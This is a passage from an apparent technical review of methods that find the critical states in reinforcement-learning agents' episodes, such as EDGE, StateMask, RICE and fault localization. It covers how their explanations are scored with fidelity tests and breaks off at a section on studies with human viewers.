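In one grid-world example, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. The mask agreed well with the hand-labelled frames. Its scores also depended on earlier events. Frames around the opening of an ordinary door scored about 81 out of 100 when the agent already had the key, but 67 when it did not. Opening the locked door scored 88. However, uneventful frames averaged about 54, so the mask is better for ranking frames than for dividing them into critical and unimportant ones.

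The same technique can compare two agents. Liu and colleagues trained the predictor to identify which of two policies had produced a video, instead of predicting the return. Both policies reached the ball, but one always entered a wrong room after picking up the key. The detector scored the frames inside that room highest.

The masked videos may introduce error. The return predictor trains on complete episodes, and an episode with missing frames has no true return, so the predictor's forecasts for masked videos are reliable only if it generalizes to them.

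How well a detector works also depends on which recordings it is trained on. Liu and colleagues trained a detector on one Pong policy and then disturbed the actions of other policies in the states it marked. For policies that differed only in their random seed, the win rate fell by 31 percentage points, less than the 63 points from disturbing randomly chosen states. With a detector trained on several policies, the drop was 85 points. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues note that EDGE, AIRS and the Deep State Identifier all depend on the quality of the recordings and have little basis for judging states outside them.

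### Predicting a failure and causing it

When EDGE explains a lost game of Pong, it highlights the last few steps, in which the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position, which may well be true, but the agent got out of position earlier. By the last few steps, the ball is probably out of reach and no action would change the result. Highlighting these steps is therefore nearly useless for finding out what the agent should have done, even though they make it almost certain that the agent has lost.

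EDGE predicted the winner correctly in 99.9% of the Pong test episodes. But the recordings include the missed ball, so a model can be this accurate without any information about when the loss became unavoidable.

The model's design makes its weights even harder to interpret. The encoder carries information forward, so a high weight on a late step may reflect an earlier event. The episode embedding comes from the last step but contributes to the number f for every step, so a high weight on an early step could depend on how the episode ended.

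The other methods share the problem to varying degrees. For the Deep State Identifier, one frame with the ball behind the paddle may be enough to predict that the agent will lose, and the method's compactness loss favors selecting few frames. When Yu and colleagues used AIRS to explain a successful network attack, it marked the last two steps, when the attacker completed its takeover and received a large bonus. RUDDER handles this better because each forecast uses only the steps so far. It assigns credit to the steps where losing becomes predictable, usually before the miss, although these may still be moments of bad luck.

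Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, test for this confusion with a small example. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, the last action determines whether the agent receives a reward. On the "luck" branch, a coin flip determines the reward, so the last action deserves no credit even if a reward immediately follows it. None of the prominent earlier methods they tried gave correct credit to both the first and the last action.

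Their own method estimates what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It simulates versions of the episode in which other actions replace some of the agent's, and keeps the original random events for as long as the simulated episode matches the recorded one. It averages over many combinations of replaced actions to give each action its share of the difference in return. The method addresses the causal question directly, but it requires a way to simulate the alternatives, which logs alone do not provide.

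Causes can be inferred from logs only if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome, and each action appears often enough. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 merges in identical traffic, and the policy chose at random, changing lanes 750 times and staying 250 times. If the average return was 2 after changing and 8 after staying, the choice of lane caused the difference. But if the car tended to stay in its lane when a lorry was near, and the logs omit the lorry, the comparison mixes the effect of the lane with the effect of the lorry. If the agent changed lanes every time, the logs contain no data on staying, and a better prediction model cannot make up for the missing data.

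EDGE receives the actions but does not compare actions in the same state in this way. AIRS and the Deep State Identifier take only states as input, so they cannot directly distinguish a bad decision from a bad situation.

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. Its method counts how often each part of the state changes after each of two actions, then uses a statistical test to identify the parts that the action controls. Selvakumar tried it on a watch-repair task in which a single decision determines the return 50 steps later. The test found the true causal structure in all 20 runs, and the agent learned the right decision in an average of 1,532 episodes, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. However, the agent was still learning and tried both actions, whereas a finished agent's logs may contain only one. The state was also small and fully visible.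 Selvakumar considered the test impractical for an agent that carries out tasks by calling software tools, and instead marked every call that changed something.

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) addresses cases where an episode can't be freely replayed. Its method assigns the reward to the event that best explains the outcome, then looks for an explanation of that event, and repeats this to a set depth. Such a chain could lead from the missed ball back to the bad position, and then to the move that caused it, if each explanation is correct. Clifford F and colleagues leave analysing agents with unknown policies and value functions to future work, and suggest first inferring a reward function from the recorded behaviour.

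With a simulator, researchers can replay an episode to test whether a step identified from the logs was critical. In one failed network attack, AIRS marked a step midway through the episode. Yu and colleagues replayed the attack up to that step, made the agent take a random action there and let it continue. This time it took over the whole network. One replay could succeed by chance, but it led them to re-examine the original run, in which the agent had kept attacking machines it already controlled. They traced this to two faults in the reward design of Microsoft's simulator: actions carried no time penalty, and attacks between machines the agent already controlled earned rewards. When they corrected both faults and trained new agents, the success rate rose from 89.3% to 99.7% on one type of network and from 80.5% to 92.5% on another.

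In the mining task, Yu and colleagues replaced the agent's action with a random alternative in each of the five states that AIRS marked most often. The average reward rose for two of the states, which suggests the agent had been making mistakes there, and fell for the other three.

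## Finding critical states by randomizing the agent's actions

Yu and colleagues replayed a failed network attack, changed one action in the middle to a random one, and let the agent continue to see whether the outcome changed. Some methods base their whole search for critical states on this kind of experiment. Changing the action makes it possible to distinguish a step that causes a failure from one that only predicts it.

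In Pong, for example, random moves reduce the agent's reward only as the ball approaches the paddle. The last frames of a lost point, which EDGE highlighted, should get low importance scores because the ball is already out of reach.

Grushin and colleagues replay the episode at least ten times for each step they test, so testing every step of a 200-step episode takes at least 2,000 replays. They stop each replay early, since discounting shrinks later rewards. If an action's effects are spread evenly over time and the discount factor is 0.99, stopping after 459 steps misses about 1% of the total effect. This shortens replays of long games but not of a 200-step game, which ends before the cutoff.

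Testing each step separately can also miss a decision spread over several steps, because the agent can correct one bad action at the next step. To find such a group, a method has to replace several actions in the same episode.

The definition of "random" also matters a little. Grushin and colleagues draw from all actions, including the one the agent would have taken, so with three options a third of the replacements change nothing. *StateMask*, by Cheng and colleagues, excludes the agent's own action. If the car from the earlier sections keeps its lane at the merge, the expected loss is 5.67 under the first rule and 8.5 under the second.

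### A method borrowed from software debugging

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, replace actions in many states at once and work out afterwards which replacements did the damage. They use statistical fault localization, a technique for finding the line of code that causes a bug. Programmers run the program on many test inputs and record which lines each run executed and whether it passed. A line is suspicious if it appears more often in failing runs than in passing ones. One common formula, Tarantula, is

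score = F / (F + P),

where F is the share of failing runs that executed the line and P is the share of passing runs that did. A line that appears in 80% of failing runs and 20% of passing ones scores 0.8.

For an agent, states take the place of lines of code. Whenever the agent reaches a new state, the program replaces the policy's action with a default action with a fixed probability. The same choice applies if the agent revisits that state during the run. The default can be a random action or a simple one that suits the task, such as repeating the previous action. A run counts as a success if its return exceeds a chosen threshold.

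After many runs, each state has four counts. Some invented ones might look like this:

| Action taken in the state | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 90 | 30 |
| The default | 10 | 70 |

Runs failed 25% of the time when the policy acted and 87.5% of the time when the default replaced it, so this state should rank high. If the two rates were equal, using the policy there instead of the default would not reduce failures.

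Randomizing the agent's actions gives a better basis for causal claims than logs of ordinary episodes. Chance determines when the default action applies, so an unrecorded influence, such as a nearby lorry, is equally likely to be present with or without the default action.

The researcher has to set the replacement rate and the success threshold carefully. If the program replaces too many actions, nearly every run fails, and if it replaces too few, most states go untested. Pouget and colleagues chose the rate by hand and adjusted the threshold until successes and failures were roughly balanced. They also had to group similar states, because there are too many possible Atari screens to keep a separate count for each. To do this, they reduced each screen to a coarse greyscale image of 18 by 14 pixels.

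To check a ranking, they built "pruned" policies, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and take a default action everywhere else. In Pong, where the default was to repeat the previous action, the pruned policy recovered 90% of the original performance by following the original policy in 21% of the states. With a random ranking, it had to follow the original policy in 79% of the states to do as well.

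However, a small share of states can account for most of the steps in an episode. In Space Invaders, the pruned policy kept 30% of the states but used the original policy on 93% of its steps. Pruned policies reached the 90% mark in 17 of the 23 Atari games, and in 13 of those 17 they still followed the original policy on more than 80% of steps. In Pong, the share of steps was 42%. The results are also somewhat optimistic because Pouget and colleagues combined four scoring formulas and took the best result at each point. Their experiments therefore support the idea that only a few decisions matter in some games, but not as a general rule.

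The default action also affects which states look important. In a grid world where the default was to repeat the previous action, states where the agent had to turn scored high and straight stretches scored low. This is nearly inevitable, because repeating is already correct on a straight stretch. With random actions as the default, the pruned policies did about as well or slightly worse in most games.

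### Training a network to mask actions

StateMask replaces the table of counts with a neural network, so it can score a state it has never encountered. This mask network is itself a reinforcement-learning agent. The original agent's policy stays fixed, and from the mask network's point of view it is part of the environment. At each step:

1. The original agent and the mask network both receive the current state.
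2. The original agent picks an action.
3. The mask network outputs 0 or 1.
4. If the output is 0, the agent's action goes ahead. If it is 1, a random different action replaces it.

The mask network learns to replace as many actions as it can with random ones without changing the agent's expected return. After training, a state's importance is the probability that the network outputs 0 there, which keeps the agent's action. The method needs only the agent's observations and a way to query the policy for actions, so it also works for PPO agents.

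Formally, training minimizes the gap

| η(masked agent) − η(original agent) |,

where η is the expected return. The absolute value matters because a random action can also help. If masking a step raises the return, the agent was probably making a mistake there, and that step is as important to an explanation as one where masking does harm.

Never masking anything would trivially make the gap zero, so Cheng and colleagues require the average masking probability to be at least some constant c between 0 and 1.

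### Closing the gap without overshooting

An obvious way to train the network is to compare the two returns after every round, but the updates may overshoot and training may never settle. If the masked agent's return is too low, the next update raises it, and if it is too high, the next update lowers it. A return just below the target may end up far above it after one update and far below it after the next.

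Cheng and colleagues instead looked for updates that cannot widen the gap. Suppose the original agent's expected return is 10 and the masked agent's is 7. Any new return between 7 and 13 is at most 3 away from the target. In general, the new return should satisfy

η(old mask) ≤ η(new mask) ≤ 2η(original) − η(old mask).

The new mask's return is unknown until the mask has been tried, so the method estimates it using data from the old mask. This estimate, called a surrogate, is the old return plus the estimated advantages of the new mask's choices in the states that the old masked agent visited. An earlier theorem bounds the estimate's error based on how much the mask's probabilities have changed. The method therefore maximizes the surrogate while keeping it below the upper limit and keeping each change in the mask small.

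The program enforces the upper limit with a multiplier, λ, which starts at zero and grows while the estimated return is too high. The final training objective is roughly

sign(1 − λ) × (PPO objective) + w × (average masking probability).

Updates raise the masked agent's return while λ is below 1 and lower it once λ exceeds 1. The last term, with weight w, replaces the requirement for a minimum masking share.

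The guarantee that the gap shrinks assumes exact quantities, but the program uses sampled returns and PPO's clipping, which only approximates the theorem's limit on change. The guarantee also covers only a masked agent that does no better than the original. If the original's return is 10 and the masked agent's is 12, the formula requires a new return of at least 12 and at most 8, which is impossible. In practice, λ should bring the return back down. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report that the gap fell steadily in all ten of their games before levelling off.

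### How well the masked agents kept their returns

Cheng and colleagues ran each agent 500 times with and without its mask and repeated the comparison three times. The masked agent's return differed from the original's by 5.17% on average. The difference was below 1% in Pong, StarCraft II and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The largest difference was 14.98%, in the card game DouDizhu, followed by 11.02% in Breakthrough, a board game in which players race to the opponent's home row.

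A small difference is necessary for a good mask but not sufficient, because a network that masks almost nothing also preserves the return. The share of masked steps matters just as much. In five of the ten games, including StarCraft II and both humanoid robot games, Cheng and colleagues set w to zero, which removes the explicit pressure to mask. The network may still mask steps where masking is harmless, since the objective does not discourage it there. In tests on Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, a larger w increased the share of masked steps but hardly affected how much the return changed when the agent acted randomly at the steps marked as critical.

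The steps marked as critical often make sense. In Kick-And-Defend, the mask network marked the moment when the kicker strikes the ball and gave little weight to the ball's flight, when the kicker can no longer affect the outcome. In a StarCraft II win, it marked the early steps, when the agent set up its economy and first buildings. The last steps scored low because the opponent's army was gone and the agent's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings without further orders.

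Some of the examples come from failures. In a lost game of Connect 4, the network marked the agent's second-to-last move. After that move, every option led to a loss, whereas a different column would have given the agent a chance to win. Marking this move is much more useful for finding out what the agent should have done than marking the final one.

Each mask is trained for one policy, so an agent that changes a lot through retraining needs a new mask. Training the mask took 20,000 steps for Pong and 80 million for StarCraft II. Scoring an episode afterward takes little compute, because the network processes each state only once.

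### A simpler objective in RICE

In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues remove most of this machinery by adding an assumption: in every state, a random action is on average no better than the policy's own. In terms of the advantage, the average of A(s, a) over random actions is never above zero. The difference between the two returns is

η(masked) − η(original) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [ P(mask | s) × average advantage of a random action in s ],

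where the outer average runs over the states that the masked agent visits. Under the assumption, every term is zero or negative, so masking can never raise the return. The absolute value is then unnecessary. To bring the masked agent's return as close as possible to the original's, it is enough to maximize it, which ordinary PPO can do.

Maximization alone would again lead to a network that never masks. Cheng and colleagues therefore pay a small bonus, α, for every masked step:

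new reward = r + α × (1 if the step is masked, otherwise 0).

Masking is now worthwhile wherever it lowers the reward by less than the bonus. If the car keeps its lane at the merge, a random action there lowers the reward by 5.67, compared with 0.33 on the open road. Any bonus between those two values makes masking worthwhile on the open road but not at the merge.

The change reduced training time by an average of 16.8% over eight tasks, because the program no longer has to estimate and compare the two agents' returns in every round. For the driving agent, training time fell from about 30.5 hours to 24.7. The explanations were comparable in quality to StateMask's on the usual test, which randomizes the agent's actions at the chosen steps. The time saved is modest, and the simpler code may matter more to a developer.

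The bonus also complicates the ranking of steps by mask probability, which *RICE* uses to pick the single most critical state in an episode. The optimal mask for this objective always masks where doing so reduces the return by less than α, and never masks where the reduction is larger. Intermediate probabilities would then arise mainly because training has not reached that optimum. They may reflect how far the network's output for a state has converged more than how much the state matters. The entropy of a PPO policy has the same weakness as a measure of importance.

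### Agents that make mistakes

Cheng and colleagues defend RICE's assumption by arguing that a trained agent performs much better than an untrained one. This is true over whole episodes, but a trained agent can still do worse than chance in one situation, as the car does if it always changes lanes at the merge. A network trained to maximize the return will mask this step and so label the mistake that causes the crash as unimportant.

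*StateMask* reports a test of nearly this design. It compares its mask network with a second one, trained simply to maximize the masked agent's return plus a term that encourages masking, on weaker agents. These were policies from halfway through training for Pong, Connect 4 and Breakthrough, and the least successful of three available kickers for Kick-And-Defend.

| Game | Return of stronger agent | Return of weaker agent | Return error, StateMask | Return error, plain maximization |
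|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.57% | 3.86% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.13 | 0.09 | 5.34% | 7.53% |
| Connect 4 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 3.05% | 5.77% |
| Breakthrough | 0.98 | −0.39 | 12.89% | 28.57% |

The errors occur with the weaker agents. Plain maximization changed their returns more in all four games, and its explanations had lower fidelity. The largest gap was in Breakthrough, where the agent lost more often than it won. Cheng and colleagues give the expected reason, which is that the network took random actions at the steps responsible for the failure because this helped the masked agent win.

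This finding is a problem for *RICE*, because refinement is meant for agents that make mistakes. The two papers do not directly contradict each other. *RICE* found comparable fidelity on eight tasks that *StateMask* did not test, and its agents may have been good enough for the assumption to hold in most states. But StateMask's original objective looks safer for an agent that fails often. A developer could at least check whether the masked agent scores higher than the original. If it does, the assumption is false.

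### What random replacement can miss

StateMask's objective can also cause it to miss mistakes. Suppose masking the lane change raises the expected return by 14, and masking a step where the car brakes just in time lowers it by 14. Masking both leaves the expected return unchanged, so the network can label both as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that helpful and harmful steps in one episode may cancel out. Because the objective uses the average return over many episodes, steps in different episodes can cancel out too.

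A random action may also be a poor substitute for the right one. The car might have 20 options at the merge, one worth 10 and the other 19 worth −5. If the agent picks one worth −5, replacing it with a random different action raises the expected return by only about 0.8, although the best action would raise it by 15. The method would give a low score to a state in which retraining could help a great deal.

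*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states as those where adjusting the policy brings the greatest gains, which suits repair better. Its method compares the agent's policy with an improved version instead of a random policy. In a key-fetching task, it identified some early critical states on the way to the key that a simpler method based on a language model had missed. One state was critical only because the original policy handled it imperfectly. However, this method requires first finding an improved policy, which is much harder than generating random actions.

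A result from Pouget and colleagues also suggests that the most important states may not be the ones where an agent most needs to improve. They ranked the states of CartPole by importance using a good policy, then compared its actions with a bad policy's. The two policies chose the same action 80% of the time in the top tenth of states, and they differed mostly in lower-ranked states. Pouget and colleagues suggest that agents learn to make the most important decisions correctly early in training. This was a preliminary experiment in one simple task, but it fits the earlier distinction between a critical state and a mistaken action.

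Random actions can also be unrealistically bad. A robot arm that has learned its task may miss its target by a few millimetres, but it is unlikely to swing in an arbitrary direction. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, therefore look for states in which a small error is enough to cause failure. They study robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Their method, SCRIM, trains an adversary that may add only a small, bounded disturbance to each of the robot's actions and tries to make the task fail. A second network estimates how likely failure is. A state's score is

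score = max over small δ of F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a),

where a is the demonstrated action, δ is the disturbance and F is an estimate that increases with the risk of failure.

In a task of picking up a hammer and driving in a nail, the score peaked just before the grasp, when the gripper had to line up with the handle. Two measures based on action values, their variance and the highest value minus the average, peaked later, during contact. Both treat all actions as equally likely, much as random replacement does. Ciftci and colleagues then retrained robots with extra weight on high-scoring states. Average success over four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%. Using the variance instead gave 49.2%, and using the highest value minus the average gave 46.0%. Success did not improve on one of the four tasks, inserting a peg.

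These results suggest that the kind of replacement deserves as much thought as the scoring formula. However, Ciftci and colleagues did not compare SCRIM with a mask network. Their score also cannot show that the agent has chosen the wrong action altogether, because it measures how fragile a good action is.

### The need for a simulator

All these methods have to let an agent act badly and watch what happens, which usually requires a simulator. Testing a single step also requires a way to return to it, by a reset or an exact replay, and Grushin and colleagues note that their procedure fails if neither is possible. Training a mask network doesn't require this, because every episode can begin from the usual starting state. Cheng and colleagues still consider random actions too risky in safety-critical settings and propose building a simulator where none exists.

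Where failures have minor consequences, training on a physical system may be enough. Ciftci and colleagues trained their adversary directly on a robot arm, using 50 attempts at stacking cubes and 150 at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Dropping a cube does little harm, and small disturbances are gentler than random actions. Ciftci and colleagues acknowledge that the same approach may be difficult where failures are serious, as they would be for a car in traffic.

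*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to identify critical states instead of randomizing the agent's actions. The prompt contains the record of a Pong episode and uses StateMask's example of the ball flying away to explain which states are not critical. The model must then list all the critical states and explain why the agent lost. This needs no extra episodes, but the answer is a judgement based on the record. Testing whether a different move would have saved the point still requires replaying the episode.

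## How explanations are scored

In most environments nobody knows the correct ranking of an episode's steps, so researchers judge an explanation by disturbing the agent at the steps marked as critical. The usual way to do this is the fidelity test, which Guo and colleagues introduced along with EDGE in 2021. Later papers adopted the test with small changes.

### The fidelity test

Altering an action in a recording is not enough. If the car had braked instead of changing lanes, it would have ended up somewhere else, and the rest of the recording would no longer describe a possible trip. The test therefore runs the episode again:

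1. The explanation method scores every step of a recorded episode.
2. The researcher selects a window of consecutive steps with high scores.
3. The program replays the recorded actions up to the start of the window.
4. Inside the window, the agent acts at random.
5. After the window, the policy takes over again and finishes the episode.

The outcome, d, is the absolute difference between the new return and the original one. When a policy has a memory of earlier observations, Guo and colleagues keep feeding observations into the network during the random window, so the memory has no gap when the policy resumes control.

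A long window usually does more damage than a short one, so the score includes a correction for length. In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues write it as

fidelity score = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d_max is the largest possible change in return, l is the length of the window and L is the length of the episode. A higher score is better. EDGE's score is log(l / L) − log(d / d_max), which has the opposite sign, so there a lower score is better.

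Because subtracting logarithms gives the logarithm of a ratio, the score compares the window's share of the maximum change with its share of the episode. It is zero when the two shares are equal.

In a 100-step episode, a method that selects a 10-step window causing half the maximum change scores ln(0.5 / 0.1) = ln 5, about 1.61. A method that selects a 20-step window causing 80% of the maximum change scores lower despite the larger effect, at ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39. Selecting a single step that causes only 6% of the maximum change would score higher than both, at ln(0.06 / 0.01) = ln 6, about 1.79.

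This preference for short windows suits someone who wants to inspect as few steps as possible. But the 20-step window may be better for investigating a crash, because it is much more likely to contain whatever decided the outcome.

### Two ways to choose the window

EDGE and StateMask take the K highest-scoring steps and test the longest unbroken run among them, so the length of this window depends on the explanation method. A method whose top steps are scattered gets a short window, and the length correction favours that method.

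This rule also ignores the order of the steps within the top K. Suppose the 20 highest-scoring steps of a drive include the three top-ranked steps, all at the merge, and a run of 12 lower-ranked steps near the exit. The test randomizes those 12 steps but not the three at the merge.

In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues instead slide a window of fixed width along the episode and pick the position with the highest average importance. Every method then has the same window length l, so the length term cancels and the comparison is fairer. A method whose window does twice as much damage scores ln 2, about 0.69, higher.

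A fixed width also caps the score at ln(L / l), which is 2.30 for a window covering 10% of the episode and 0.92 for one covering 40%. In a game where any mistake is fatal, a randomly placed window would reach this maximum too. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of random windows of the same length.

In games that end in a win or a loss, a single replay either flips the result or leaves d at zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The change therefore has to be averaged over many episodes before the logarithm is taken, as in *RICE*.

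### Comparisons between methods

Guo and colleagues compared EDGE with four alternatives in Pong, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend. All four also learn to predict the final reward from recorded episodes:

- Saliency methods measure how sensitive a trained network's prediction is to each step. Guo and colleagues tried six variants and used the best.
- An attention network learns weights for the steps as part of making its prediction.
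- Rationale Net learns to select a subset of the steps and predicts from those.
- RUDDER credits each step with the change in the forecast.

EDGE had the best fidelity in all three games at every K. It also did best in most settings on two simpler tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, where the agent receives reward throughout the episode.

In *StateMask*, Cheng and colleagues compared their mask network with EDGE, the lazy gap and a method based on state values. They used ten games, with 500 trajectories per game and K set to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps. The mask network scored highest in every game at every K, and also came first for the weaker agents in four of the games. Its lead over EDGE was especially clear in DouDizhu and StarCraft II. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the long episodes, which EDGE's statistical model handles poorly.

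The win over the value-based method does not count against the *HIGHLIGHTS* formula. Cheng and colleagues cite *HIGHLIGHTS* as a source of the value-based method, but *HIGHLIGHTS* uses the difference between the highest and lowest action values, while their version ranks states by V(s), the expected return. V(s) does not measure how much the choice of action matters. Guo and colleagues gave much the same reason for the low fidelity they found when they ranked steps by a value network's output in their supplement, so their result does not count against the formula either.

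The lazy gap was also at a disadvantage because it needs action values, which several of the agents did not have. Cheng and colleagues had to approximate them, so the lazy gap's lower scores may partly reflect approximation errors.

In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues added the missing control, randomly chosen steps. They compared these with their simplified mask and with StateMask on eight tasks, again with 500 trajectories each. The two masks scored about the same, and both beat random choice on every task. Varying the masking bonus from 0.0001 to 0.01 changed the scores little. Beating random choice is better evidence that mask networks find steps that matter than ranking well against other explanation methods, since all the methods in a ranking could be poor.

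### Random actions in new games

The fidelity test disturbs the same episodes that the method explained. A harder test is whether the explanation carries over to new episodes. Guo and colleagues found the 30 steps that were most often critical in 2,000 episodes the agent had won, then made the agent act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. They present this as an attack on the agent, but it also tests the explanation.

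With EDGE's steps, the win rate in Pong fell by 65.5 percentage points, compared with 30.3 for the best alternative. EDGE's lead was small in the two robot games, at 35.1 points against 33.9 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 43.5 against 41.2 in Kick-And-Defend. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues report p-values of 0.35 and 0.28 for these two differences, based on three runs per method, so both could easily be due to chance.

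In *StateMask*, Cheng and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 10% of the steps randomized. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate fell in the eight games that have winners.

| Game | EDGE | State value | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10.5 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
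| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.3 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 17.2 |
| Breakthrough | 6.5 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 88.7 |
| DouDizhu | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |

The steps StateMask picked did the most damage in every game, but the margin ranged from about 70 points in Breakthrough to almost nothing in Kick-And-Defend. The Pong agent originally won about 91% of its points, so a fall of 84.9 left it winning almost none.

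The differences often shrink when more steps are random. At 30%, all four methods lowered the StarCraft II win rate by 97 points. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, every method except EDGE lowered it by about 62 points. A humanoid robot that moves randomly for almost a third of the game will probably fall over whichever steps the method picks. In Pong, the state-value method's result rose from 0.4 points at 10% to 70.1 at 30%, close to EDGE's 71.1. Comparing methods at a single percentage can therefore be misleading, and small percentages usually separate them best.

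EDGE's results also differ between the two papers, though not in every game. In Pong, randomizing 20 of 200 steps lowered the agent's result by 64.0 points in the EDGE paper, close to the 63.0 in the table, even though the agents were different. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, randomizing 20 steps lowered it by 29.3 points in the EDGE paper, but randomizing 10% of the steps lowered it by only 2.6 in *StateMask*. Both teams took the You-Shall-Not-Pass agent from the same public collection, and the papers share several authors. Differences in how they counted or aligned the steps may explain the gap, but it is much larger than most of the differences between methods.

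Liu and colleagues, who developed the Deep State Identifier, tested it in Pong by disturbing the agent's actions in the 30 states their detector scored highest. The win rate fell by 77.7 points when the detector was trained on videos of one policy and by 85.9 points when it was trained on videos of several. They compare these drops with a 65.5-point drop for EDGE, a figure they copied from the EDGE paper.

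In the control experiment, disturbing 30 randomly chosen states changed the win rate by 54.9 points. (The paper prints this figure without a minus sign, but it is evidently a fall like the others.) That is only about 11 points less than the fall with EDGE, and far more than the 20 to 30 points with the four alternatives that EDGE had beaten. The comparison is rough because the experiments may not match in every detail, but it suggests that much of the damage in Pong comes from disturbing the agent at all, regardless of which states are chosen.

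Random choice may do so well because 30 steps scattered over an episode usually include some in which the ball is approaching. A method that picks steps close together near the end of a point may disturb the agent only after the point is decided.

### Tests against known answers

A more direct check compares a method's answer with a known one. In their grid world with the key and the locked door, Liu and colleagues labelled the states they considered critical, such as those just before the agent picks up the key or opens a door, and compared the labels with the detector's choices.

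The reported F1 score combines precision, the share of marked frames that carry a label, with recall, the share of labelled frames that the detector marks. The complete method scored 80.3%. A version trained with only the importance preservation loss scored 69.0%, even though it marked every frame as critical.

The second figure is a baseline for judging the first. A detector that marks every frame as critical has perfect recall, so its F1 score depends only on the fraction of frames labelled critical. If Liu and colleagues computed F1 in the usual way, this detector's score of 69.0% means that about 53% of the frames were labelled critical. The method scored 11 points higher.

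The labels also record what the researchers thought was important, which may differ from what changes the return. Liu and colleagues note that more complex environments have no such labels, so they used disturbed actions for Pong.

In some recent tasks, such as Selvakumar's watch-repair task and the coin-flip example of Li, Lee and Bareinboim, the correct explanation follows from the rules. These tasks can expose a method that confuses prediction with causation, but they are much simpler than driving or StarCraft II.

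Solved games could provide exact answers in a more demanding setting. A program that plays Connect 4 perfectly can identify the moves that turned a won position into a lost one, and those moves could serve as labels for thousands of games. *StateMask* cites a 1988 analysis of perfect play, but only to support one marked step, an opening move in the centre column. These labels would need care, because a move that loses to a perfect opponent may be harmless against the agent's actual opponent.

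### Weaknesses of the fidelity score

Mask networks learn from how random actions affect the return, which the fidelity test also measures. EDGE learns only from recordings of undisturbed play, so a mask network's higher score partly reflects the similarity between its training and the test. A test with smaller disturbances, like the errors that Ciftci and colleagues used, might rank the methods differently.

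Another weakness, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge, is that the test uses only one unbroken window. A trip may have one critical moment at the merge and another at a junction two minutes later. The test covers only one of them, so a method that finds both may score no better than a method that finds one. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several windows in future work.

The most serious problem for diagnosing failures is that d measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a win that becomes a loss counts the same as a loss that becomes a win. The Pong agent in *StateMask* won about nine points in ten, so most of its test episodes were presumably wins, and the result of a win can only get worse. The average score therefore mostly measures how well a method finds the states where a win is easily turned into a loss.

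The result of a lost episode changes only if the agent wins instead, and random actions seldom produce a win. If only one of the six other columns would have saved a lost game of Connect 4, a random different move picks it one time in six, so the measured change is small even when a method correctly marks the mistaken move. Reporting lost episodes separately, with the sign of the change, would be more useful to a developer.

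A high score also does not mean that a better action existed, since critical steps that the agent already handles well score high too. The forced-action replays of Clifford F and colleagues come closer to what a developer needs.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* makes a related complaint that definitions of critical states vary widely between methods. It also prompts the language model to name a corrected action where one is needed, and a replay could test that action instead of a random one. Even so, the paper uses explanation fidelity to compare methods.

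Chance can also inflate the score. If the game or the policy involves luck, a replay may end differently even when nobody disturbs the agent. For example, if an agent that wins 60% of its games replays one from the start, the two results will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). These differences do not cancel out, because d is an absolute value. An early window leaves more of the game to luck than a late one, so it can score higher for that reason alone. Researchers could correct for this by replaying each episode from the same point without random actions and subtracting the change that still occurs. The true criticality of Grushin and colleagues largely avoids the problem because it averages signed differences over repeated trials.

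### Other scores

Guo and colleagues report two further measures in their supplement. One, which they call explainability, keeps only the top K steps of an episode and checks how confidently the prediction model still identifies the correct result. This tests whether the explanation reflects the prediction model, which may have learned the wrong reasons for the agent's success. Explainability did not always agree with fidelity. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a saliency method had better explainability than EDGE but lower fidelity.

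The other measure, stability, is based on how much an explanation changes when the researchers add a little noise to the recorded states and actions. EDGE is perfectly stable because its standard version gives the same weights to every episode. A list of steps picked at random once and reused for every episode would be equally stable, so this measure is useful only alongside evidence that the explanation is correct.

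Pouget and colleagues reverse the fidelity test with pruned policies, which keep the agent's actions in the top-ranked states and replace them everywhere else. This checks whether good decisions in the critical states are enough for a good return, while the fidelity test checks whether bad decisions there are enough to ruin it. The two tests can give different results. If a robot needs a steady gait throughout the episode, randomizing its actions in one short window may make it fall, but acting well only in that window will not be enough for it to finish.

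None of these scores measures whether an explanation helps correct the agent. Some later work on language-model agents measures this by changing the suspected step and checking whether the failed run then succeeds.

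## Studies with human viewers

Fidelity tests don't involve people, but an explanation is useful only if someone can act on it. Seeing an agent's critical states might help people judge how good the agent is, predict what it will do in a new situation, or find the cause of a failure. A person may be able to do one of these without the others. For example, a passenger may rightly conclude that the car from the earlier sections is unsafe without knowing where it will crash, or expect a crash at the merge without knowing whether the lane change or the late braking would cause it.

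### Judging an agent

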